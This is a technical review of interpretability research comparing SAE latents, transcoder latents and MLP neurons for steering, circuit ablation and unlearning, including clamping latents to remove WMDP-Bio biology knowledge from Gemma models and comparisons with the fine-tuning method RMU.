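Duan tried to predict a latent's side effects from properties available without steering. The study covered 300 latents in each of four settings: GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M with ReLU SAEs, Gemma-2 2B with a JumpReLU SAE, and Llama-3.1 8B with a TopK SAE.

To measure what each latent did, Duan added its decoder vector with $\alpha = 1$ at the last token of a text. A second SAE at a later layer showed which other latents changed. Let $C$ be the average number that changed by more than 0.05, out of a fixed set of frequently active latents. Let $E$ be the average length of the change in the logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities. The collateral spread is

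$$\frac{C}{E+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is only a rough measure of side effects. It counts later latents that ought to change because they represent the target concept, and it divides by the total effect on the output, wanted or not. Duan also measured stability, meaning how consistently a latent moved the logits in the same direction from one text to another.

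The predictors included crowding (how close a latent's decoder vector is to those of other latents), how often other latents are active at the same time, and the effect the decoder vector would have on the logits if it went straight to the output matrix. Duan fitted a linear regression to four fifths of the latents and used it to make predictions for the rest. In a separate test, Duan used predicted stability and collateral spread to pick groups of 25 to 32 "clean" and "messy" latents, then steered with them on new text.

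| Setting | Rank correlation between predicted and actual $C$ | Collateral spread: "clean" group | Collateral spread: "messy" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions were moderately accurate, but their practical benefit varied by model. Choosing "clean" latents reduced the collateral spread by about a quarter in Llama, 13 per cent in GPT-2 small and only 4 per cent in Gemma. In Pythia the difference could be due to chance. Stability improved clearly only in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

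Duan fitted a new regression in each setting, so the results do not show that a formula learned on one model works on another. The best single predictor of $C$ was crowding in GPT-2 small (correlation 0.47), but the direct effect on the logits in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). The type of SAE mostly changed along with the model, so it is unclear which of them caused this difference. When Duan kept the Llama model and switched to SAEs with four times as many latents, the regression still beat simpler baselines, but choosing latents by their predicted scores worked less reliably.

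Steering strength may be a more serious obstacle to forecasting side effects. In GPT-2 small, the advantage of "clean" latents in collateral spread was already smaller at $\alpha = 2$. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma-2 9B to values between 100 and 575 to get useful steering, and a forecast made at $\alpha = 1$ may not hold for edits that large. Similar predictors could be computed for MLP neurons, which also have output vectors and activation frequencies, but Duan tested only latents.

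## Which neurons are used as the baseline

Several of the neuron baselines described so far were weak. MIB's masks selected hidden dimensions of the residual stream, and many of the candidates for SHIFT's neuron ablation were also hidden dimensions. Well-chosen MLP neurons might have done better.

Arora and colleagues showed that a few MLP neurons are enough to control verb agreement. The evidence is mixed on whether people can understand what the neurons represent. Whether removing them leaves other tasks intact is a separate question, and the one that matters for side effects. Li and Subramani tested this directly, and MLP neurons did about as well as SAE latents.

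### Verb agreement in Pythia-70M

An influential result against neurons came from Marks and colleagues, who studied verb agreement. They looked for the smallest circuit (a subset of the model's units that accounts for a behaviour) that makes Pythia-70M prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They used four types of sentence, and the harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

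To test a circuit $C$, they ran the model with every unit outside the circuit set to its average. They measured $m$, the average difference in log-probability between the two verb forms, and calculated

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else gives a second score, completeness, which is 0 if the rest of the model cannot do the task.

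A node is one unit at one token position. Fewer than 100 SAE latent nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neuron nodes to explain half.

The gap is partly due to how the nodes were counted. The latent circuits could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single node, although it is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such a node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, and they also tested circuits without error nodes. The SAEs also had 64 latents for every coordinate of the activation, so the search had many more units to choose from. Small latent circuits were not always enough, either. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

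The more serious problem is that these "neurons" were coordinates of the layers' outputs and the residual stream.

### MLP neurons before the output matrix

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. For the MLPs, they tested both the output coordinates and the MLP neurons.

A small example shows why MLP neurons are a privileged basis and the MLP's output coordinates are not. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1, so the rotation has changed the result. Rotating the MLP's output or the residual stream, however, need not change what the model does.

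Circuits built from output coordinates are probably larger because one neuron's output vector can have nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. Describing one neuron's signal may therefore take thousands of coordinates.

Arora's group chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences per type and tested them on 40 others. The hundredfold difference mentioned earlier between MLP neurons and output coordinates comes from their plots of faithfulness and completeness against circuit size. The highest-scoring neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

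Circuits built from MLP neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents. Arora's group closed this gap by changing how they ranked the neurons.

### A better ranking of neurons

The first ranking used integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had done. This method works like the score for knowledge neurons, with the reference value taken from a version of the sentence in which the subject is switched from singular to plural or the reverse.

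The replacement, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one gradient. It gives unit $v$ the score

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde m(x)}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\tilde m$ is the model's output computed in a simplified way. The attention patterns, the scale used for normalisation and the nonlinear part of each MLP's gate all stay fixed at their values on $x$. The output is the same as before, but the gradient ignores how these quantities would respond to a small change.

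RelP also corrects the gradient for neurons whose activation is the product of two terms. Suppose the terms are 3 and 2 and both grow in proportion to the input. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 12, twice the neuron's activation of 6, so RelP halves the gradient.

A poor ranking can make good units look bad. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) compared the estimated and actual effects of replacing activations in GPT-2 Large, on a task that requires identifying the indirect object of a sentence. For MLP outputs, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP but only 0.006 with ordinary gradients, so choosing units by ordinary gradients would have been almost the same as choosing them at random.

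With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement. RelP improved the circuits of latents from MLP SAEs only slightly and did not help those from residual-stream SAEs, so neurons caught up with SAE latents partly because RelP's new ranking suited neurons better.

MLP neurons also kept their advantage over output coordinates when Arora's group used zero ablation, when the ranking used only the original sentences, and on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. But the group did not test Pythia-70M. The 1,500 neurons may partly reflect that older model's design, since Arora's group suggests that newer MLPs with two-term neurons may be sparser. Each circuit contained only one kind of unit, so attention presumably kept working normally while the group ablated MLP neurons. If so, the 200 neurons are only the part of the mechanism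 that runs through the MLPs.

These results support the claim that a few MLP neurons can control a task. A completeness near 0 means that ablating the circuit removes verb agreement, which is a strong effect on the target task. Neither score measures the effect on the model's other abilities.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried changing single steps in the model's reasoning. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

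For this question, RelP found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

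One neuron had a similar effect across a set of 50 such questions. Its automatically generated description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora's group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

These edits changed one step of the reasoning and apparently left another intact, which is some evidence of specificity. But the researchers did not test whether the model kept other abilities, such as naming the capitals of countries. They also chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so these neurons do not show how interpretable the other 234 were.

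### Removing one task's circuit and testing the others

Li and Subramani measured how removing one task's circuit affects other tasks. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, finding the indirect object, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC science questions.

They ranked units on 1,000 examples of each task, with RelP and with a version of integrated gradients called EAP-IG. The top 10 per cent of units for each example formed that example's circuit, and a task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They then zeroed the units in each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

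Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B .$$

This measure is zero if ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does. It differs slightly from a side effect, which is the damage that ablating one circuit does to the other tasks. But averaged over all six tasks, the two comparisons give the same result, because each pair of a task and another task's circuit counts once in both.

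The table shows the average accuracy gap in percentage points. The last column is the median percentage of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

| Units | Ranking | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Shared with task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4 |
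| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5 |

Ablating attention heads and whole MLPs was hardly specific, partly because the tasks share these larger components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Even removing only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's usually damaged the other tasks about as much as the target. Addition was an exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

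Ablating MLP neurons was much more specific. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of ARC questions. With zero ablation and EAP-IG, the gap ranged from 20 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 44 in Qwen3-4B.

The two rankings mostly chose different neurons for the same task. On average, only 16 per cent of the neurons that either method selected were selected by both. Yet the two sets were about equally specific, so several different sets of neurons seem to be good choices for the same purpose.

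A fixed set of neurons may still miss part of a behaviour. In Li and Subramani's study, the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. Ablating them damaged most tasks far more than ablating random neurons did, but left accuracy on the indirect-object task unchanged. Stricter selection did not help. When neurons had to appear in 85 per cent of examples instead of half, the accuracy lost relative to random neurons fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19.

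### The same test with SAE latents

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B with latents from SAEs on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. They kept the reconstruction errors at their original values and ranked latents and neurons by the same method. The gaps in this table are percentages of each task's normal accuracy.

| Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG | SAE latents | MLP neurons | Attention heads and whole MLPs |
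|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity gap | 28.3 | 29.7 | −0.2 |
| Average number of units in a task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 | not compared |
| Share of an example's circuit in the task's circuit | 17.3 | 9.4 | 91 to 100 |

Latents and neurons were about equally specific, and their gaps differed by at most 8 percentage points on any task. Neither showed a gap on Boolean logic or the indirect-object task. On the other four tasks, the gap averaged about 42 per cent for latents and 45 per cent for neurons.

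This comparison is fairer than most of the earlier ones because Li and Subramani selected both kinds of unit by their estimated effect on the answer and set both to zero. The target effects were also similar. For both kinds of unit, ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent on the colour and ARC questions.

Neither intervention was precise enough to remove one ability without substantially harming others, though. These four tasks lost 26 to 31 per cent of their accuracy when another task's circuit was ablated, whether the circuit consisted of latents or neurons.

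Latents achieved these effects with a tenth as many units, partly because of the selection rule. Selecting the top 10 per cent of neurons gave about 24,000 of the model's 240,000 on each example. For latents, the rule counted only those whose activation differed between the original and altered prompts, and selecting 10 per cent of these gave about 1,100 to 3,100. A circuit with fewer units is easier to inspect, but using fewer units did not make the ablation more specific.

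The two control sets also had different effects. Ablating the addition latents removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, but this loss was at most 75 percentage points larger than the loss from ablating random latents. Ablating random latents must therefore have removed at least a quarter of the model's accuracy, whereas ablating random neurons apparently removed none. The random latents all came from those that responded to the task's prompts, but the random neurons were not selected this way, so the difference does not show that latents are generally more harmful to ablate.

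The result comes from only one model and one family of SAEs. A check with RelP gave similar results, but most of the tasks have little in common, so the experiment does not show how well either intervention would preserve subtraction while removing addition. Latents might have an advantage when abilities overlap this closely, or both kinds of unit might fail.

### Transcoder latents that resemble neurons

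Neurons and latents might perform alike partly because some latents are nearly neurons. The evidence comes from transcoders, which work like SAEs except that they predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses transcoders that span several layers to trace a model's computation step by step. Researchers who applied this approach to the Dallas question found the same six kinds of step that Arora's group later found with neurons.

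In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent in 13 public transcoders with the input and output directions of the MLP's neurons. They counted a latent as neuron-like if its two vectors each had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because each sign corresponds to a different input direction.

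The table shows how common these latents were two thirds of the way through some of the models, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Latents in the layer | Neuron-like, % of latents | Neuron-like, % of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0 | 56.1 |
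| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2 | 59.2 |

Neuron-like latents were usually a minority of the dictionary but accounted for most activations, because they were active much more often than other latents. They were rare in early layers.

The matching latents' activations also tracked those of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used each neuron's activation to predict on which tokens its matching latent would be active. The median AUC was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the neuron's activation perfectly separates tokens where the latent is active from tokens where it is not.

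However, two edits can differ greatly even when their cosine is 0.7. Suppose a latent and a neuron always have the same activation, and their output vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.7. By Li's formula for comparing ablations, the squared length of the difference between the two edits is $1+1-2\times0.7=0.6$ times the squared length of either edit, so the difference is 77 per cent as long as either edit. Ablating a latent that barely qualifies as neuron-like could therefore have quite different side effects from ablating the neuron.

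Neuron-like latents have an advantage when a result needs to carry over to another dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds. When each transcoder had about 262,000 latents, about 20,400 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and 12,600 of these were neuron-like. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the number with a match only to 22,000.

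Their main results are about transcoders for single layers of ordinary dense models. Most of the latents in the comparisons above came from SAEs trained on the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers, so those latents may match a single MLP neuron less often.

### Strong and weak activations

In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely, a neuron-like latent was active on only about a third as many tokens as the neuron it resembles. This is compatible with the high AUC, since the latent could behave like the neuron with a higher threshold.

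The difference may matter for side effects because neurons seem to be more polysemantic when they are weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test to measure how distinctive each unit's activating texts are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on the most strongly activating texts, but noticeably worse on texts drawn from the full range of activations.

Ablating a neuron everywhere also removes these weaker activations, while ablating the matching latent leaves many of them intact. Ablating a neuron only where its activation is high could give a similar benefit without a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare the side effects of these options.

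Some specific concepts also appear to have a latent but no neuron. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The latent responded to the intended phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 on the original detection task. A neuron can therefore detect a phrase very well in a test without responding mainly to that phrase, so ablating it would probably affect other text.

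In one case, removing neuron-like latents also strongly affected the target task. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched these neurons and removed their contributions, which lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. They did not report the effect on other tasks.

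## Unlearning with SAE latents and the damage it caused

Unlearning means removing a body of knowledge, such as dangerous biology, from a trained model without harming the rest of its knowledge. Side effects are harder to avoid here than when removing one fact or skill, because there is no sharp line between dangerous and ordinary biology. Farrell and colleagues tried to unlearn dangerous biology by clamping SAE latents. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping did more damage to unrelated knowledge than an existing fine-tuning method did.

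*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) explains why a developer might want unlearning. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find prompts that get past the refusal. A model that lacked the dangerous knowledge could not provide it even then.

### The WMDP-Bio test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as the history of bioweapons and the genetics of viruses. The experts who wrote the questions chose topics close to dangerous knowledge but left out the most sensitive material so that they could publish the test. An unlearning method can also use a forget text, made up of biology papers on which the questions are based, and a retain text from Wikipedia.

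Farrell's group worked with the chat versions of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma-2 2B. Gemma 2B answered 560 questions correctly, but guessing would get about 318 right, so the group kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. A model that always picked the first option would be right under only six of those orderings. For Gemma 2B, 172 questions passed. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, which later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, reports that 522 passed.

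Even some of these questions can be answered without knowledge of biology. The longest option is correct in 42 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions. When Farrell's group showed Gemma 2B only the options, without the question, it still chose correctly under every ordering of the options for 39 of its 172 questions. Those answers could stay the same after an edit that removed only knowledge of biology. If an edit damaged the model's ability to compare options, the lower score would look like successful unlearning.

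The group measured side effects using accuracy on MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and the increase in loss over 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The same filter left 97 of the MMLU questions for Gemma 2B and 300 for Gemma-2 2B.

The filter makes the MMLU test less sensitive because it keeps the answers the model is surest of. The choice of subjects matters even more. Li and colleagues describe a fine-tuning method, CUT, that lowered the Zephyr-7B model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent. Its accuracy on all of MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but its accuracy on the virology questions dropped sharply. A test on Farrell's four subjects would not have detected this damage, whether fine-tuning or latents caused it.

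### One latent about natural selection

Farrell's group trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 9 of Gemma 2B, halfway through the model. Latent 9163 responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. When the group tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, it was active mainly on the correct option, that human activity puts selective pressure on bacteria.

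The group clamped the latent to a fixed value wherever it was active. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to values as low as −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15, probability shifted from the correct answer to one particular wrong answer, which had a probability above 0.99 by about −20. Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not fall at any clamp value down to −30. The loss on web text stayed very low, although it grew by several orders of magnitude once the clamp passed the point where the answer flipped.

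The edit made the model answer wrongly under 19 of the 24 orderings. Its five remaining correct answers are about what guessing would produce, but the model had switched from one confident answer to another rather than guessing. Farrell's group points out that destroying knowledge is different from replacing it with something false, and that it is unclear which is easier or more desirable. Results for other latents and questions ranged from 2 to 24 orderings.

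Of the latents the group clamped, only the biology ones changed the answer with small side effects. Randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question either had no effect or changed the answer with large side effects.

Unlearning required clamping the latent to a negative value, which made the intervention less selective. The latent's highest activation was 10.88 on WMDP-Bio text and 2.6 on web text, so if it were set to zero, the maximum change would be about four times as large on hazardous text as on ordinary text. Clamping it to −20 changes it by up to 30.9 on hazardous text and up to 22.6 on ordinary text, a ratio of only 1.4. The clamp therefore changes the latent almost as much when text barely touches on the topic as when it discusses the topic fully. A change that large also disturbs features with overlapping directions.

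### Choosing many latents

Clamping a single latent unlearns only some of the questions. To unlearn more of them in Gemma-2 2B, Farrell's group used a public SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 3. They measured the share of tokens on which each latent was active in the forget text and in the retain text. They discarded latents that were active on too many retain tokens (more than 1 per cent, for example) and ranked the rest by how often they were active in the forget text. They then clamped the top 10, 20 or 50.

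This rule limits the side effects of each latent but not those of the whole set. With a limit of 1 per cent, 10 latents together could disturb up to 10 per cent of ordinary tokens, and 50 latents up to half. The real figures would be lower, because many latents fall well below the limit and related latents often respond to the same tokens.

The rule also doesn't account for a latent's effect on the output. On Gemma 2B, the group tried an alternative that used gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the correct answer. They clamped the 20 highest-scoring latents for each question to see which ones changed the answer. They then dropped any latent that caused more than a few errors on unrelated MMLU questions, along with the 3 to 5 per cent that greatly raised the loss on web text without helping to unlearn anything. Screening out harmful latents directly in this way worked only slightly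 better than selecting by frequency, which suggests that poor selection was not the main problem.

### The fine-tuning method RMU

The group compared the clamps with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its training loss as

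$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h'(x)-c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h'(x)-h(x)\rVert^2 .$$

$h(x)$ is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, and $h'(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The vector $u$ is random but fixed throughout training, and $c$ scales it. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the single point $c\,u$. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original model's, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

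If RMU training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the hazardous text was about. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model's predictions close to random, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical. Farrell's group saw a sign of this in Gemma 2B, which chose option A for 62 per cent of questions after RMU, up from 25 per cent.

RMU and clamping may work in similar ways. Farrell's group cites an earlier finding that removing one direction from an RMU model's activations restores a significant part of the lost knowledge. This suggests that the fine-tuned model partly learns to detect hazardous text and add a large vector to its activations. A clamped latent does the same, using its encoder to detect the text and its decoder to supply the vector. But RMU's training penalises changes to activations on ordinary text, while the SAE's latents were trained only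 to reconstruct activations. The comparison is therefore similar to that between trained subspaces and SAE latents on *RAVEL*, where training against side effects also helped considerably.

### More wrong answers but less added loss

On Gemma-2 2B, Farrell's group clamped the latents to values from −1 to −100. For RMU, they tried three values each of $c$, $\alpha$ and the layer. The two methods reached similar levels of unlearning. At those levels, clamping reduced accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. Clamping 10 latents increased loss less than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of latents made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

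For each method, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* reports the combination of settings with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among those that kept at least 99 per cent of the MMLU answers. RMU had more chances to produce a good result, since three values for each of three settings allow 27 combinations, while the clamps had 12. However, the later rerun found the same order. MT-Bench, the last column, tests conversation quality.

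| Gemma-2 2B, chat version | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | MMLU, four subjects | Human ageing only | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Clamped latents | 59.2 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 7.21 |

When both methods were held to about the same small loss on MMLU, the model kept 59 per cent of its hazardous answers after clamping and 50 per cent after RMU, a difference of nearly 50 questions. Both results are well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The MT-Bench difference is small enough to be noise.

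All the MMLU questions that the model stopped answering correctly after clamping were about human ageing, the subject closest to biology. The percentages correspond to only three questions, so this could be chance, but we would also expect this pattern if the damage spreads to related features first.

The disagreement between MMLU and loss on web text probably comes from which tokens each method affects. If the clamped latents are active on 1 per cent of ordinary tokens, even severe damage on those tokens barely raises the average loss. But if those tokens are scattered at random, a 100-token question has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and attention can carry the disturbance to the end of the question, where the model picks its answer.

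RMU shows the opposite pattern. Its new weights affect every token, so small changes can add up in the average loss without being large enough to overturn a confident answer. Its training also protects Wikipedia text, which is probably closer to questions about history and geography than a typical web page is. Some of the added loss may also be intended, since web text includes some biology. Farrell's group did not test these explanations. One way to test them would be to measure the loss separately on tokens where the latents are active.

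The more relevant measure depends on how the model will be used. For answering factual questions, it is MMLU, on which RMU does better. Later methods that limit when the clamp applies, including the one in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), reportedly cause less damage.

### The direction or the size of the push

A clamp might work only because it adds a large vector whenever the text is about biology, in which case almost any vector would work. To test this, Farrell's group paired each chosen latent with a random one and, whenever the chosen latent was active, clamped the random one instead. This edited the same tokens in a different direction.

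On Gemma-2 2B, the random directions produced much less unlearning and added more loss. Edit size is unlikely to explain this, because the random edits were probably a little smaller. Clamping a latent to −20 moves it by 30 if its activation was 10, but by 20 if it was inactive. For this model, the latent's direction contributed to both the target effect and the specificity.

On Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well for unlearning as the latents' decoder vectors. Detecting biology text and pushing the activations hard in a random direction seems to have been enough. This result doesn't support the idea that a latent's decoder vector makes an edit precise, because any specificity came from the encoder. An MLP neuron that detected the same text equally well could have triggered the same push.

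The two experiments used different SAEs and different ways of choosing latents, as well as different models. One used a public SAE at layer 3 with about 59 active latents per token, and the other used the group's own SAE at layer 9 with about 20. The latents for Gemma-2 2B came from the frequency rule, while those for Gemma 2B came from the search that screened out side effects. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A claim that a clamp works because of what its latent represents therefore needs this control for the particular model and SAE. The same was true for the private medical data in the study by Lee's group.

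### Erasing Harry Potter from Gemma-2 2B

Hazardous biology may be unusually hard to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. The Harry Potter books have a more distinctive vocabulary, and a student project, Bau Lab's *Machine Unlearning Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove knowledge of them from Gemma-2 2B by zeroing latents that were strongly active on prompts about the books. The students measured perplexity on the first book and on Wikipedia text with references to Harry Potter removed.

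| Latents set to zero | Wikipedia perplexity | Increase | Harry Potter perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | – | 26.9 | – |
| 439 at layer 0 | 284.0 | 15.5 times | 243.6 | 9.0 times |
| 180 at layer 12 | 54.1 | 2.9 times | 137.6 | 5.1 times |
| 200 at layer 25 | 39.2 | 2.1 times | 46.5 | 1.7 times |

Only the edit at layer 12 hurt the model's performance on Harry Potter text more than on other text. It still nearly tripled perplexity on unrelated text, though the students describe its collateral damage as minimal. After this edit, the model repeated itself but still described Harry Potter as a fictional character from a series of novels by a British author. After the edit at layer 0, the model responded to a question about healthy eating by repeating the word "a".

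Some of this damage is easy to understand from the latents. Those at layer 0 included one each for mirrors, academic staff and sports tournaments. Each has some connection with the books, but removing it would also affect a lot of other text.

The experiment cannot show how much damage the ablation did, though, because the students replaced the model's activations with the edited SAE reconstruction and did not test the unedited one. Farrell's group ran that test on Gemma-2 2B with an SAE from the same public collection, at a layer they do not name. The unedited reconstruction raised the loss on web text by 0.86, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The same increase in loss would raise the Wikipedia perplexity from 18.4 to about 44, which would account for most of the increase at layer 12 and all of it at layer 25.

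This estimate is rough because the texts differ and the layers may too, but it suggests that the reconstruction could have harmed performance on general text more than removing the latents did. The extra increase on Harry Potter text at layer 12 is better evidence that removing the latents affected the target, though an SAE may reconstruct fiction less well than encyclopaedia articles. Running the unedited reconstruction on both texts would settle the question.

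A more basic problem may be that the edit was made in the wrong place. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream after each layer's MLP, but Bau Lab says the edit was made at the layer's input. If that is accurate, every SAE received activations from one layer too early. The layer 0 SAE would have received unprocessed token embeddings, which could by itself explain the collapse. The baseline figures are also uncertain, because the students took them from typical results for the model and may not have measured them on the same samples.

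Farrell's clamps seem to have avoided the damage from SAE reconstruction. Setting latent 9163 to zero left the model almost unchanged, which would be surprising if the group had discarded the reconstruction error.

### Unlearning scores in SAEBench

The *SAEBench* tests include an automatic version of Farrell's experiment. For each SAE, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 settings, combining two limits on activity in the retain text, sets of 10 or 20 latents, and four clamps from −25 to −200. They keep only the settings that leave accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions above 99 per cent, and take the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among them. Higher scores are better, so the score is presumably one minus that accuracy.

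Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a score of 0.08 for a public SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. If this score is the share of hazardous answers removed, the best acceptable clamp left 92 per cent intact. The rerun of Farrell's method at layer 3 would score about 0.41 on the same scale.

The layer seems to explain much of the difference. Karvonen's group found that unlearning worked best at earlier layers. At the latest layers they tested, 19 in Gemma-2 2B and 31 in Gemma-2 9B, SAEs of every size scored near zero. Attention may already have copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt by those layers, so editing the earlier tokens would have little effect.

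A score near zero may mean that the clamps were too weak to change the hazardous answers, or that they changed those answers but caused too many errors elsewhere to score well. Judging whether latents are specific requires knowing which happened, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

The cut-off also makes the score unstable. With about 300 MMLU questions, the test rejects any setting that causes more than two or three errors, so one more wrong answer can eliminate an SAE's best result. This may partly explain a result in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs of several designs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and ran the *SAEBench* tests on each. Unlearning was the test most sensitive to the configuration, and some SAEs trained on little data did well at it. A difference between two SAEs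 on this test is therefore weak evidence that one has cleaner latents. The same caution would apply to a small difference between latents and neurons.

### Pruning neurons

Researchers have also tried to unlearn by pruning, or permanently deleting, neurons. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) ranks neurons by how important they are to the data to be forgotten relative to the data to be kept, which is similar to Farrell's rule for latents. In the OPT and Galactica model families, pruning neurons in the feed-forward layers was more selective than pruning them in the attention layers. One possible reason is that the feed-forward layers were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Models trained without dropout may tolerate pruning less well.

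*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes DEPN, a pruning method that finds the neurons to remove by adding up gradients on private text. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends pruning to models that process images as well as text.

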